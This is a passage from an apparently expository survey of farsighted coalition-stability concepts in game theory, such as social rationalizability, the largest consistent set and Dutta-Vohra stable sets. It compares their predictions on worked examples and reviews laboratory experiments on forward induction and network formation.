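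Guarino also proves that the observer doesn't have to be sure that people maximise expected utility. Someone might follow only one rule, which is to prefer a plan to another if it does at least as well in every relevant case and better in some. The observer can't distinguish this person from an expected-utility maximiser by seeing a single choice.

### Games where rankings settle everything

In games with perfect information and no relevant ties, the ranking-based procedure predicts the backward-induction outcome, as strong rationalizability does by Battigalli's theorem. When two of a player's strategies separate at some history in such a game, they lead to endings that the player is not indifferent between. So if one weakly dominates the other in the payoff table, it is strictly better from the history where they separate. The procedure therefore removes exactly the strategies that a pure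 strategy weakly dominates. Guarino then uses a 1997 result by Leslie Marx and Jeroen Swinkels that, in these games, removing weakly dominated strategies in any order leads to the backward-induction outcome.

Guarino's solution of Reny's game mistakenly removes Bob's "stop" in round 3. By the definition, this strategy fails in round 2, while Ann's "continue twice" is still on the list. In round 3, none of Ann's remaining strategies reaches Bob's first move, so there is nothing left to test there.

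Guarino applies the procedure to voting and to games in which a player can burn money. In the voting model, an odd number of people choose between alternatives in a series of majority votes, each between two options. They vote one at a time in a fixed order, and nobody is indifferent between any two alternatives. The procedure then selects the backward-induction outcome. A voter is indifferent between two votes only if the same alternative wins either way, in which case everyone else is indifferent too. In the money-burning game, Ann can publicly destroy some of her money before she and Bob choose simultaneously. One combination of choices gives Ann her best result, and Bob's choice in it is his best reply to hers. If each unit she can burn is small enough, the only prediction is that she burns nothing and gets that result. She would not settle for a worse result if burning one more unit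 would secure the best one, so Bob can expect her to aim for the best one even if she burns nothing.

### The derived game without caution

The rules of the derived game don't depend on utilities, so the analyst can apply iterative conditional B-dominance to it directly. Guarino solves the game for each number of stages and, like Herings and colleagues, keeps the outcomes that appear for infinitely many game lengths. These outcomes are called ordinally socially rationalizable.

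Weak dominance cannot form cycles, so in every round each player always has at least one strategy that no pure strategy weakly dominates, and that strategy passes. The rest of the existence proof is the same as for social rationalizability.

But a prediction that excludes nothing would also meet this condition, and the procedure often excludes nothing. In Example 1, where one person can move from x0 to x1 or to the better x2, it keeps both x1 and x2, just as strong rationalizability without caution does. In Examples 2 to 5, it removes no strategies, because strong rationalizability without caution removes none and the test based on rankings can't remove more from the same lists.

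This is because Guarino leaves out the cautious conjectures that the original method mostly relies on. Guarino acknowledges the difference and says the procedure is easy to adapt, but doesn't write out the cautious version.

### Building a cautious version

The appendix to Guarino's paper contains the result we need. Suppose that, at each information set, a player's conjecture must give positive probability to every remaining strategy of the other players that leads there. Then some such conjectures and some utility that fits the player's ranking justify a strategy s if and only if no remaining pure strategy weakly dominates s at any information set that s allows.

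This makes the test simpler than B-dominance. A cautious player can't ignore any of the others' remaining strategies, so the only set Q to check is the full set of them. The analyst can also ignore the order of moves. If a strategy is weakly dominated after some history, the player could switch to the better strategy after that history and follow the original everywhere else. This combined plan weakly dominates the original in the payoff table. If an earlier round removed the combined plan, a remaining strategy that does at least as well takes its place.

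The cautious procedure therefore works as follows:

1. For each player, compare every two remaining strategies against every combination of the others' remaining strategies, including the dummy player's orderings.
2. Remove every strategy that another one weakly dominates, for all players at once.
3. Repeat until a round removes nothing.
4. Find the outcomes that the remaining strategies can produce, and keep those that appear for infinitely many game lengths.

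In other words, this is iterated admissibility restricted to pure strategies and rankings, so it allows correlated conjectures.

In Example 1, one round of elimination is enough, because agreeing only to x2 weakly dominates every other strategy. This rules out x1 and leaves x2 as the prediction. Example 2 takes two rounds. For individual 2, moving on from x1 weakly dominates stopping there. Once stopping is eliminated, individual 1 always does better by staying at x0 than by leaving, so the prediction is x0.

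In the other three examples, rankings alone also give the same answers as social rationalizability, because each strategy that the original method removes is weakly dominated by a single pure strategy. So in all five examples, rankings lead to the same predictions as Bernoulli utilities, with and without caution.

Rankings alone give a wider prediction in the game with the investor, the founder and the regulator. Starting a project is better for the founder than holding the money if the investor pays for the second phase, and worse if the investor doesn't. Neither choice weakly dominates the other, so holding the money survives even if its payoff is only 1.

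### When rankings exclude too much

If players aren't cautious, the ranking-based prediction contains every outcome that is possible under any utilities that fit the rankings. This may fail when players are cautious, because the order in which weakly dominated strategies are eliminated can affect the outcome. In the following game, Ann chooses between an old and a new contract while Bob chooses one of four actions. Ann's payoff is listed first.

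| Ann's choice | Bob: left | Bob: right | Bob: safe | Bob: gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New contract | 1, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Old contract | 1, 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

With rankings alone, round 1 removes only "gift", which is always worse for Bob than "safe". The new contract is then never better for Ann than the old one, and it is worse if Bob chooses "safe", so round 2 removes it. Bob then expects the old contract and chooses right, which leaves a single prediction.

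Now suppose the numbers are Bernoulli utilities that both players know. Tossing a coin between left and right is worth 1.5 to Bob, more than "safe", so round 1 removes "safe" as well as "gift". Ann now gets 1 whatever happens, so she has no reason to avoid the new contract. The procedure removes nothing else, and four outcomes remain possible, including two with the new contract.

If Ann doesn't know how Bob feels about risk, she has a reason to keep the old contract, and the prediction from rankings is appropriate. But if the players know each other's attitudes to risk and only the analyst doesn't, that prediction may exclude the actual outcome. The analyst should then solve the game with several plausible sets of utilities and include every outcome that any of them allows.

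## How the predictions compare with other concepts of farsighted stability

Social rationalizability predicts where a negotiation will end, given where it starts. Most other theories of farsighted coalitions identify outcomes that would last if they were already in place. They compare outcomes directly, using people's rankings and who can move from one outcome to another, without building a game.

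### Stable sets and Harsanyi's objection

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed the oldest of these concepts, the stable set, in 1944. An outcome y dominates an outcome x if some coalition can replace x with y and all its members prefer y. A set of outcomes is stable if it meets two conditions:

- Internal stability: no outcome in the set dominates another outcome in the set.
- External stability: for every outcome outside the set, some outcome in the set dominates it.

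The core excludes any outcome dominated by another, even if the other would not last, whereas a stable set excludes an outcome only if some outcome in the set dominates it.

Dominance looks just one move ahead. Dutta and Vartiainen (2020), in *Coalition formation and history dependence*, recount the objection that John Harsanyi raised to this in 1974. It applies to the following environment:

x0 (1, 1) —{1}→ x1 (0, 0) —{2}→ x2 (2, 1)

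No outcome dominates x0, because individual 1 would lose by moving to x1. The only stable set therefore consists of x0 and x2. Harsanyi argued that individual 1 should move anyway, since individual 2 will then move to x2.

Indirect dominance deals with this objection. An outcome y indirectly dominates x if a chain of moves leads from x to y, and everyone in each moving coalition prefers y to the outcome that the coalition replaces. Here x2 indirectly dominates x0, whatever individual 1 gets at x1, because individual 1 prefers x2 to x0 and individual 2 prefers x2 to x1.

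The farsighted stable set uses indirect dominance in both conditions, and here it contains only x2. Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra reformulated Harsanyi's version in 2015, limiting how a coalition can affect outsiders' payoffs.

The farsighted stable set requires every coalition in a chain to gain, but not to make its best move. This is why it gave the wrong prediction in the case where player 1 leaves a hoping to reach c, although player 2 would choose d.

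### The largest consistent set

The farsighted stable set is optimistic, because a coalition will move if there is at least one chain of moves that ends well for it. Chwe's (1994) largest consistent set is pessimistic, since the possibility of a single bad ending can deter the coalition from moving.

A set Y is consistent if it contains exactly the outcomes x that pass the following test. For every coalition S and every outcome y to which S can move from x, there is an outcome z in Y such that

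- z is y itself, or z indirectly dominates y, and
- at least one member of S does not prefer z to x.

The outcome z is a possible ending that would deter this member from joining the move. Several sets can be consistent, but Chwe proved that one of them, the largest consistent set, contains all the others. It is never empty when the number of outcomes is finite, and an analyst can find it in three steps:

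1. List all the outcomes.
2. Test each one, taking z from the current list, and remove those that fail.
3. Repeat with the shorter list until no outcome fails.

Example 2 shows how this works:

x0 (1, 1, 0) —{1}→ x1 (2, 0, 0) —{2}→ x2 (0, 0, 0) —{3}→ x3 (0, 1, 0)

The largest consistent set contains x3 because nobody can leave it. It also contains x2, because individual 3 gets 0 at both x2 and x3 and so gains nothing by moving, and x1, because individual 2 gets 0 at both x1 and x2. It excludes x0, where individual 1 can move to x1 and get 2 instead of 1. Only an outcome that indirectly dominates x1 could deter her, and there is none because nobody strictly gains from a later move.

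### Xue's standards of behaviour

Licun Xue argued in 1998 that farsighted people should consider how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. Xue's concepts therefore assess paths, which are sequences of outcomes that coalitions can bring about, although people still value a path only by its final outcome.

A standard of behaviour lists the acceptable paths from each outcome. At any point on a path, a coalition may leave it by moving to some other outcome z, after which it expects play to follow an acceptable path from z. A standard is stable if the paths it excludes are exactly those that some coalition would leave. Xue defined two versions, which differ in when a coalition leaves:

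- Under the optimistic standard, it leaves if all its members prefer at least one acceptable path from z to the path they are on.
- Under the conservative standard, it leaves only if there is an acceptable path from z and all its members prefer every such path.

### Four examples side by side

Herings and colleagues designed Examples 1 to 4 to show where these concepts go wrong. The table's column for the largest consistent set lists every outcome that would last once in place. The other columns list the outcomes people could end up with if they start at x0.

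| Example | Social rationalizability | Largest consistent set | Optimistic standard | Conservative standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x2 | x1, x2 | x2 | x2 |
| 2 | x0 | x1, x2, x3 | x0 | x0, x1, x2, x3 |
| 3 | x1, x2 | x1, x2 | None | None |
| 4 | x0 | x0, x1, x2 | x0, x1, x2 | x0, x1, x2 |

In Example 1, one person can move from x0 to x1 or to the better x2. The largest consistent set correctly excludes x0 but includes x1, and Herings and colleagues object that no sensible person would choose x1. But x1 is in the set simply because nobody can leave it. The set doesn't predict whether the person will choose x1 or x2.

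Ignoring players' best choices does more harm when another player has to anticipate those choices. Dutta and Vohra show this by changing their example so that player 2 prefers c to d. Player 1 also prefers c to a, so player 1 should leave a. The largest consistent set still contains a, because player 1 might fear that player 2 will choose d.

Example 2 is more serious because the largest consistent set excludes x0, which could well last. Individual 1 gains by leaving x0 only if individual 2 stops at x1, and individual 2 is indifferent between stopping there and moving on to x2. The mistake depends on this indifference. If individual 2 liked x2 even slightly more than x1, then x2 would indirectly dominate x1, individual 1 would have a reason to stay at x0, and the largest consistent set would include x0.

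In Example 3, two firms each want their own technical standard. No path from x0 is acceptable under either of Xue's concepts, because at least one firm would always rather deviate. If the path stays at x0, either firm would rather move. If it leads to x1, firm 2 would rather go to x2, and if it leads to x2, firm 1 would rather go to x1.

A gap like this also affects the predictions at earlier outcomes. Herings and colleagues add an outcome x3, from which individual 1 can move to x0. Both firms get −1 at x3, which is worse for them than any other outcome. But because there is no acceptable path from x0, individual 1 has no basis for predicting what leaving x3 would lead to, and both standards make staying there the only acceptable path. Social rationalizability predicts x1 or x2, as long as the game has at least two stages.

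In Example 4, both individuals like the status quo best, yet Xue's standards allow individual 1 to move from x0 to x1 and get 1 instead of 3. This happens because the standards exclude a path only if some coalition would rather move somewhere else, and staying at x0 doesn't count as a move. Adding moves from x0 to itself fixes the problem for the optimistic standard but not for the conservative one.

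### The case for doing without a game

Chwe meant the largest consistent set to be a weak test that lets us rule out outcomes with confidence but may leave in some implausible ones. By that standard, including too many outcomes is forgivable, and only Example 2 counts against the set. Chwe also acknowledged other gaps, including that a coalition considers what others will do after it moves but not what they will do if it does not move.

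These concepts also have a practical advantage. Social rationalizability requires an analyst to accept the rules of the derived game, which create many of the ties that cautious conjectures are needed to break. The largest consistent set needs no such rules, and a single calculation covers every possible status quo.

Kimya (2020), in *Equilibrium coalitional behavior*, adds that the derived game makes simple problems hard. Herings and colleagues needed several pages to prove something that seems obvious, that players who can jointly choose among several outcomes will choose the one they all like best. Kimya's concept gives this answer at once, but only because it treats the group as a decision-maker that would not pass up a move all its members prefer. Like Ambrus, Kimya makes an assumption about groups, whereas Herings and colleagues reason from individual choices, so their longer proof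 shows more.

### Shared expectations

Coalitions can have contradictory expectations about the same event under the farsighted stable set and the largest consistent set. Dutta and Vohra illustrate this with five outcomes. Player 1 can move from a to c, and player 2 can move from b to c. Player 3 can then move from c to d or e, and likes both equally. Player 1 gains only if the final outcome is e, and player 2 only if it is d.

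The farsighted stable set excludes both a and b, because player 1 hopes for e while player 2 hopes for d. The largest consistent set includes both, because each player fears the outcome that the other hopes for. If everyone expected the same choice from player 3, exactly one of a and b would be stable.

Dutta and Vohra therefore assume that everybody shares one expectation. For each outcome, it specifies which coalition will move next and where, or that nobody will move. The outcomes at which nobody is expected to move form a rational expectations farsighted stable set if three conditions hold:

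1. No coalition can gain by leaving one of these outcomes, given what everyone expects to happen next.
2. Every coalition that people expect to move prefers the final outcome to the one it replaces.
3. No such coalition has another move that would lead to a final outcome all its members like better.

A stronger version also considers other coalitions that include at least one of the people expected to move. It requires that no such coalition has a move leading to a final outcome that all its members prefer.

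The assumption can change the predictions a great deal. Suppose three people are dividing a sum of 1, and any division needs the consent of person 1 and at least one of the others. In one of the farsighted stable sets that Ray and Vohra found, person 1 gets 0.4, and persons 2 and 3 can split the remaining 0.6 in any way. To upset a division outside this set, persons 2 and 3 may walk out, leaving everyone with nothing, because they expect all three to agree on a new division afterward. Which division they expect depends on the one they are rejecting.

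With a single expectation about what follows a walkout, this no longer works. Dutta and Vohra construct a set that meets even their stronger condition and contains only three divisions, such as these:

| Who agrees | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Persons 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Persons 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

Assuming shared expectations also rules out failures to agree that social rationalizability allows. Under social rationalizability, two towns that want different sites for a bridge may end up without one because each expects the other to give in. If the towns share an expectation, they can't each expect the other to give in, so Dutta and Vohra's concept predicts that they will build the bridge, but not which site they will choose.

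### When no shared expectation works

Dutta and Vohra prove that their stronger version has a solution in a large class of voting games, but neither version always has one. For example, suppose three people are looking at a flat for two. They would all rather share with anyone than be left out, but person 1 prefers person 2 to person 3, person 2 prefers person 3 to person 1, and person 3 prefers person 1 to person 2.

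If a lease is final, the basic version allows any of the three possible pairs. The stronger version has no solution, because the person left out can always propose a pairing that they and one of the two flatmates both prefer.

If the person left out can also break up a pair that has already moved in, there is no stable set, no farsighted stable set, and no rational expectations farsighted stable set. Social rationalizability still makes a prediction, but it depends on the number of stages. Suppose persons 1 and 2 start out sharing, and the only possible move is for the person left out to join someone who prefers them to their current flatmate. With one stage, person 2 leaves to live with person 3. With two stages, person 2 stays, because person 3 would go on to leave person 2 for person 1. With three stages, person 2 leaves, because person 3 would now stay with person 2. If person 3 left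 for person 1, person 1 would have time to go back to person 2.

Dutta and Vartiainen guarantee a solution in every finite game by letting the shared expectation depend on history. They argue that this is also realistic, since people prefer to join those they have had good experiences with and avoid those they no longer trust. However, many more outcomes can then count as stable.

Social rationalizability and Dutta and Vartiainen's concept both let behaviour depend on history. Under social rationalizability, a past move matters because others learn about the person's plans from it. Dutta and Vartiainen let people respond to the past in any way that everyone expects, as long as their moves are still good.

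They also prove that their solutions always lie inside the largest consistent set. Dutta and Vohra's solutions are a special case, so they lie inside it too. All of these concepts therefore exclude x0 in Example 2. Like Chwe's, they require movers to gain strictly, so nobody expects individual 2 to move on from x1.

### Joint plans and pre-emptive moves

Kimya also assumes that everyone has the same plan in mind, which assigns one action to each outcome, but allows coalitions to change several actions at once. Every member of the coalition must prefer the new path at every point where an action changes. A plan is an equilibrium coalitional behaviour if no coalition can make such a change.

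Sometimes no plan meets this condition. If the lease on the flat is final, for example, some pair would always change the plan. Under Kimya's second concept, credible equilibrium coalitional behaviour, a change does not count if further changes could leave one of the people who started it no better off than before. If the plan is for persons 1 and 2 to share, person 2 might switch to person 3, but person 3 could then switch to person 1 and leave person 2 with nobody, so the first switch is not a credible threat to the plan. Every finite game has a solution under this concept, and all three pairs are possible in the flat example, as they are under social rationalizability.

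When moves can't form a cycle, backward induction gives Kimya's solutions. They match social rationalizability in Examples 1, 3 and 4. In Example 2 they allow x1 as well as x0, because individuals 2 and 3 may break ties either way, whereas a cautious individual 2 always moves on.

Kimya's framework can also include payoffs that people receive before the final outcome. In one example, two people take turns deciding whether to do each other a favour, which lowers the giver's payoff by 1/2 and raises the receiver's by 1. If they do this once, neither does the other a favour. If they repeat it indefinitely and are patient enough, refusing every time is no longer a solution, because together they can switch to a plan of returning favours. Social rationalizability can't represent this because its payoffs depend only on the final outcome.

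Karos and Robles (2021), in *Full farsighted rationality*, address the gap that Chwe acknowledged. They argue that people who compare moving with the status quo are not fully farsighted, because the status quo may not last. In Karos and Kasper's earlier working paper, *Farsighted Rationality*, a coalition likewise has beliefs about what others will do both if it moves and if it stays.

A small example shows why this matters. A farmer has a field that is worth 3 to her and that she can sell for 2. The council can take the field without paying, which gives it a payoff of 1. The council gets 0 if she sells first or if neither of them acts.

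Dutta and Vohra's concept requires everyone who moves to end up better off than at the outcome they replace. The farmer would rather keep the field than sell it, so the concept predicts that she won't sell and the council will take the field. A fully farsighted farmer instead compares the 2 she gets from selling with the 0 she will get if she waits, so she sells.

Social rationalizability takes this into account without an extra assumption. Round 1 removes the council's strategy of leaving the field alone, so in round 2 the farmer agrees to sell. The dummy player's ordering determines who acts first. Kimya's credible version also allows both the sale and the seizure.

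### Should expectations be shared?

Dutta and Vohra regard optimism and pessimism as ad hoc, and prefer to base expectations on what the next coalition would want to do. Their argument is good when the next coalition has a single best move, but weaker when player 3 is indifferent between d and e, because player 3's interests then give nobody a reason to expect one rather than the other. The assumption that everyone expects the same choice then needs another justification, such as custom or an earlier discussion.

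Under social rationalizability, player 1 may stay at a or leave it, depending on what she thinks player 3 will do. Player 2 may expect player 3 to do something else, and both beliefs are reasonable even though one may turn out to be wrong.

Dutta and Vartiainen cite a 2020 paper on farsighted stability by Francis Bloch and Anne van den Nouweland that also lets individuals hold different beliefs about the path of future moves. This brings stable sets closer to rationalizability, which also restricts beliefs to what others could rationally do.

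In a 2022 paper, Luciano Pomatto applied forward induction to matching markets, such as those between workers and firms. Participants don't know everything about their potential partners, and they interpret an offer by assuming that whoever made it is as rational as possible. A matching is stable if keeping it is a rationalizable choice for everyone. Pomatto proved that this definition is equivalent to an existing definition of stability under incomplete information, which theorists had stated without describing how people reason.

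*Rationalizable Behavior in Matching with Externalities* (2026) extends the study of beliefs to matchings in which people care how others are matched. Two people who consider leaving their partners for each other have to predict how everyone else will then pair up. Who the new partner would be determines who is left, and therefore what they are uncertain about. The paper assumes common belief that pairs, as well as individuals, are rational.

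### What researchers now use

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses several of these approaches, and much of it assumes less foresight than Chwe did. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* studies which voting rules would survive if a group could use its current rule to vote on replacing it. In one version of the model with myopic voters, only a dictatorship survives, and the paper introduces forward-looking voters partly to look for less pessimistic results.

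Farsighted stability has also been applied to climate agreements. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* reviews earlier models in which myopic countries, each assuming that the others will stay if it leaves, form agreements of at most four members. In other models, all countries join because each assumes that its departure would destroy the agreement. Farsighted countries instead work out who would leave next. In the paper's own model, countries follow only paths that leave them at least as well off as acting alone. Charging a country for leaving can make the stable agreement larger.

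Researchers also still use the older, myopic concepts. *von Neumann-Morgenstern stable sets in job matching problems* (2026) applies the original stable set to workers and firms, finds that it can include inefficient outcomes, and leaves the farsighted version for later work. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) finds that people who move one step at a time may never reach a stable arrangement, even when one exists.

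Complete foresight may be the wrong assumption for large networks. Ten people can form 45 different links, which makes about 35 trillion possible networks. *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (2025) models individuals as myopic and cautions against assuming that people can form perfect expectations about future networks. Also in 2025, P. Jean-Jacques Herings and Abhimanyu Khan published a study of network stability under limited foresight, and Ata Atay, Ana Mauleon and Vincent Vannetelbosch published one on limited foresight in priority-based matching.

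### Choosing a concept

The choice depends on what the analyst wants to know and on what the people involved can plausibly expect from each other.

| Question | Suitable concept | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes are unlikely to last, whatever the procedure? | Largest consistent set | Ties can exclude an outcome that would last |
| Where will a one-off negotiation end if people may misjudge each other? | Social rationalizability | The answer can depend on the rules and length of the derived game |
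| What will last among people who know what to expect from each other? | Dutta and Vohra's concept, or Dutta and Vartiainen's if it has no solution | Several shared expectations may be possible |
| What will people do if they also care about payoffs along the way? | Kimya's credible version | Coalitions can coordinate on any joint plan that benefits all their members |
| Will someone act early to prevent a worse move by others? | Social rationalizability, or Karos and Robles's approach | Concepts that compare a move only with the status quo will miss this |
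| How will a very large network develop? | A model with myopic people or limited foresight | People may avoid a move if they can see one step further |

An analyst with time for only one check can calculate the largest consistent set and see whether it contains the status quo. If social rationalizability predicts that the status quo will last but the largest consistent set excludes it, the first thing to look for is a tie like individual 2's in Example 2. Changing one of the tied payoffs slightly in each direction will show whether the concepts differ on foresight or only on what people do when they are indifferent.

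## Whether people reason this way: evidence from experiments

A prediction from the derived game assumes that people look several moves ahead and that they treat what someone gave up earlier as evidence of what that person will do next. Experimenters can test both assumptions. A negotiator may do only the first, foreseeing a chain of replies but never asking why the other side made its last offer. In the small examples of Herings and colleagues, no choice depends on why someone moved earlier, so the evidence on foresight matters more there.

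### Giving up an outside option

Experimenters have studied versions of the concert game since around 1990. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, found that giving one player an outside option changes how people play, but found only limited support for forward induction. They attribute part of the effect to a focal point, an outcome people settle on because it stands out. Offering the option to only one player draws attention to that player, so both may settle on her favourite concert without inferring anything from what she gave up.

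Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, report a test in which the focal point favours the other outcome. In 1989 and 1990, 154 students in Bonn played the following game for 50 rounds, with a new random partner each round. The first player's points are listed first.

| First player's plan | Second player chooses the unequal split | Second player chooses the equal split |
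|---|---|---|
| Out | 7, 4 | 7, 4 |
| In, then the unequal split | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |
| In, then the equal split | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

If the players care only about their own points, strong rationalizability predicts that they get 9 and 3 points, by the same three rounds of elimination as in the concert game. Fewer than 2 percent of plays ended that way. First players stayed out in 88 percent of plays. This was the better choice, because going in for the unequal split yields more points on average only if the second player accepts it with a probability above seven ninths. Second players accepted it only 18 percent of the time.

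In about half of all rounds, chosen at random, the students played the same game without the outside option. Only 4 percent of second players chose the unequal split in those rounds, so the option did move them toward forward induction, but far less than it predicts. They may also have learned from experience instead of drawing an inference, since second players were later more willing to accept the unequal split in sessions where more first players had tried for it.

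One rival explanation is fairness. Some people would rather get nothing than accept 3 while the other player gets 9, and if more than two ninths of second players feel this way, the first player does better by staying out than by trying for the unequal split. Another is limited depth of reasoning. A first player who thinks the second player chooses at random expects 4.5 points from trying for the unequal split, and so stays out. Balkenborg and Nagel doubt that this fully explains the result, because forward induction predicted play well in an earlier experiment with a symmetric concert game, which had no equal split.

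In *Forward induction*, Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016) asked people playing a concert game with an outside option to report their reasoning in detail. Many understood forward induction very well, and they were more likely to play accordingly than those who simply thought that the first mover has an advantage. But some first movers who understood the signal didn't trust the other player to understand it. They could carry out round 2 of the elimination themselves, but in round 3 they didn't count on the other player having done so.

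Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016) tested strong rationalizability directly in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* They had 50 students play six games, eight times each, against a computer. One was Reny's four-move game, with the student playing Bob. The students knew that the computer always played a best response to some plan the student might have, and it often continued at move 1. When it did, Bob should continue according to forward induction but stop according to backward induction.

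On the whole, the students' choices fitted strong rationalizability. But Ghosh and colleagues don't consider this conclusive, because a student could make the same choices by guessing how much risk the computer would take from then on, without considering what it had already given up.

### Burning money

In the money-burning game, forward induction predicts that the first player gets her favourite result without destroying any money. Huck and Müller (2005) tested this in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages* and found that first players burned money only about 6 percent of the time. First players gained no advantage when they saw the game as a payoff table, but they did when they saw it as a sequence of moves. To find out why, the experimenters also let first players choose between two identical games, a choice that can't signal anything. This produced a similar advantage, so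 people may simply give way to whoever moves first.

A simpler, pictorial version of the game worked better. Of 96 students in Wrocław, half could burn money deliberately. They did so in 37.5 percent of rounds, and second players then gave way more often. The other half pressed a key without knowing whether it would burn money, and burning had much less effect on later play. An eye tracker followed 16 of the students. As second players, they looked at what the first player had turned down in 62.5 percent of rounds when the choice was deliberate and 14.1 percent when it was accidental.

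These students seem to have read burning as a signal, as forward induction requires. Few took the further step of inferring anything from a decision not to burn. First players who kept their money got their favourite result only about 12 percent of the time, although under the full argument they should always get it.

### Looking ahead in networks

Most experiments on farsightedness use networks. Two people can form a link if both agree, and either can break it alone. This setting is a social environment in which the outcomes are networks and the coalitions are pairs and individuals.

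In *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games*, Teteryatnikova and Tremewan (2019) had 144 people play in groups of three, half in each of two games. For 30 seconds, players could propose, accept or break links at any time, and every second they received a payment that depended on the current network. The percentages show how often a network was still in place at the next payment.

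| Network | Payoffs in Game I | Still in place | Payoffs in Game II | Still in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three links | 22 each | 92% | 22 each | 79% |
| Two links | 32 in the middle, 17 at each end | 45% | 18 in the middle, 24 at each end | 52% |
| One link | 30 for each linked player, 6 for the third | 68% | 30 for each linked player, 6 for the third | 89% |

Myopic theories predict that only the full network lasts in Game I. With one link in place, a linked player can raise their payoff from 30 to 32 by also linking to the third player. But the two players at the ends, who would get only 17 each, would then link to each other, and everyone would get 22. A player who foresees this has a reason to leave the single link alone, and people did so more often than not. The single link lasted more often with practice, up from 63 percent of the time in the first ten rounds to 74 percent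 in the last ten.

In Game II, myopic theories predict that only the network with a single link lasts. A player in the full network can go from 22 to 24 by breaking a link, but the player now in the middle, who gets 18, would gain by breaking another. The first player to break a link would then end up with either 30 or 6, depending on which link the middle player breaks. Theories in which a single bad ending can deter a move, such as those based on Chwe's largest consistent set, predict that the full network lasts, and it usually did. When a second break followed, the player who had broken the first link ended up with 30 only 45 percent of the time, for an average payoff of about 17, less than the 22 from keeping the full network.

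The full network also splits the money equally, so people might have kept it because it was fair. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan compared the two games and found no sign that they did. But in both games the network that myopic theories predict was the most stable. Paying people every second may have contributed, because it rewards short-term gains that don't count in a social environment.

In the experiment reported in *Limited farsightedness in network formation* (Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues, 2016), people needed to look only about two steps ahead and were paid only for the final network. The results were evidence against both pure myopia and perfect foresight. Networks that are stable under either theory failed to emerge if someone who looked a few steps ahead would want to leave them. The results depended on how much foresight a network needed rather than how efficient it was.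 *Myopic or Farsighted?*, a 2011 working paper by the same four authors, had drawn a bolder conclusion, strongly rejecting myopia and supporting farsighted stability.

Larger groups seem to look less far ahead. *Dynamics and stability of social and economic networks* (Carrillo and Gaduh, 2021) found that people in groups of six mostly chose what was best in the short run, though some were more sophisticated than others.

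*Essays on Network Formation and Farsighted Behavior* (Dekel, 2023) contains the strongest evidence for foresight. Groups of four started with no links, and one randomly chosen member at a time could form or break a link. The game normally ended when all four agreed to stop, and payoffs depended only on the final network. Myopic players would stop at two separate pairs, worth 20 to each person. In 87 percent of rounds, groups instead reached the outcome predicted by theories that allow people to move early to prevent a worse move by others, such as Karos and Robles's theory.

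That outcome, with every possible link in place, gives everyone 40, the best equal payoff available. A group could have aimed for it without any such reasoning, simply because it wanted the best equal payoff, and anyone could keep the game going by refusing to stop. But Dekel has separate evidence that foresight played a part. Before the network game, participants answered questions about a counting game in which two players take turns adding one, two or three tokens to a basket, and whoever adds the fifteenth wins. Those who did well were much less likely to make short-sighted moves in the network game.

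Pre-emption fared worse in *Contests with sequential moves*, an experiment in which people spend resources to win a prize. In theory, the first mover should invest so much that later movers give way, but later movers competed anyway, and first movers learned to invest less.

### Testing the theory with complete plans

If the first player stays out in 88 percent of plays, an experimenter who only watches the game rarely sees what the second player would have done. The strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967, solves this by asking everyone for a complete plan in advance and then playing the plans against each other. The experimenter can then check the plans with the ranking-based test that Guarino proposes. In the concert game, each failure has its own meaning:

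| Plan | Fails in round | What the experimenter can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes in, then chooses Stravinsky | 1 | No belief or attitude to risk makes this plan rational |
| Bob chooses Stravinsky | 2 | He may be rational, but he doesn't explain Ann's going in by a rational plan |
| Ann stays out | 3 | She may be rational, but she doesn't count on Bob to explain her move that way |
| Ann goes in, then chooses Bach; Bob chooses Bach | Never | The plans are consistent with strong rationalizability |

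A result that matches the prediction is weaker evidence than one that contradicts it. Bob may choose Bach because he sees it as the obvious choice, so the experimenter also needs to know what he would do if Ann had no outside option.

Balkenborg and Nagel collected plans for both situations in five final rounds. Second players chose the equal split in both situations in 77 percent of their plans. These plans pass round 1 but fail round 2 if the players cared only about their own points. In another 19 percent, second players followed the pattern that forward induction predicts, accepting the unequal split only if the first player had given up the outside option. First players stayed out in 89 percent of their plans, almost the same as in ordinary play, so asking for plans does not seem to have changed their behaviour.

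However, ranking outcomes by each person's own points may be a mistake. For someone who prefers 0 each to a split of 9 and 3, the equal split is always the better choice, so a plan that seems to fail round 2 is rational. The experimenter therefore has to ask how people rank whole outcomes, including what the others get.

### What this means for the derived game

No experiment seems to have tested social rationalizability itself. Dekel's experiment comes closest, because only the final outcome counts and people can keep changing the network until they agree to stop. But they move one at a time and need nobody's consent. In the derived game, everyone decides at once, and a coalition can move only if all its members agree.

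A direct test would be easy to run using Examples 3 and 4. In both, two people each agree to or block a single move, and the prediction is that both agree in Example 3 and both block in Example 4. The experimenter could collect the plans without saying how the order of moves will be chosen. This would mainly test whether people hold cautious conjectures. Most of the predictions in the examples depend on such conjectures, and none of the experiments above isolates them. The ranking-based test would have to be the cautious version, because no plan in these two examples can fail the version without caution.

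Until someone runs such a test, an analyst can reasonably assume that people in small groups foresee one or two replies to their own move, especially if they have some practice and the others' reasons for replying are easy to see. Predictions that depend on a longer chain of replies are less reliable, and a myopic model may predict large groups better.

The evidence gives less support to exclusions that depend on forward induction. People sometimes infer the intention behind a costly choice, but they often don't rely on others to make that inference. An analyst should therefore note the round in which each outcome is eliminated, and keep an outcome in the forecast if it is eliminated only because one player relies on another to make the inference. This matters most when the inference leads to an unequal result and a fairer one is available.
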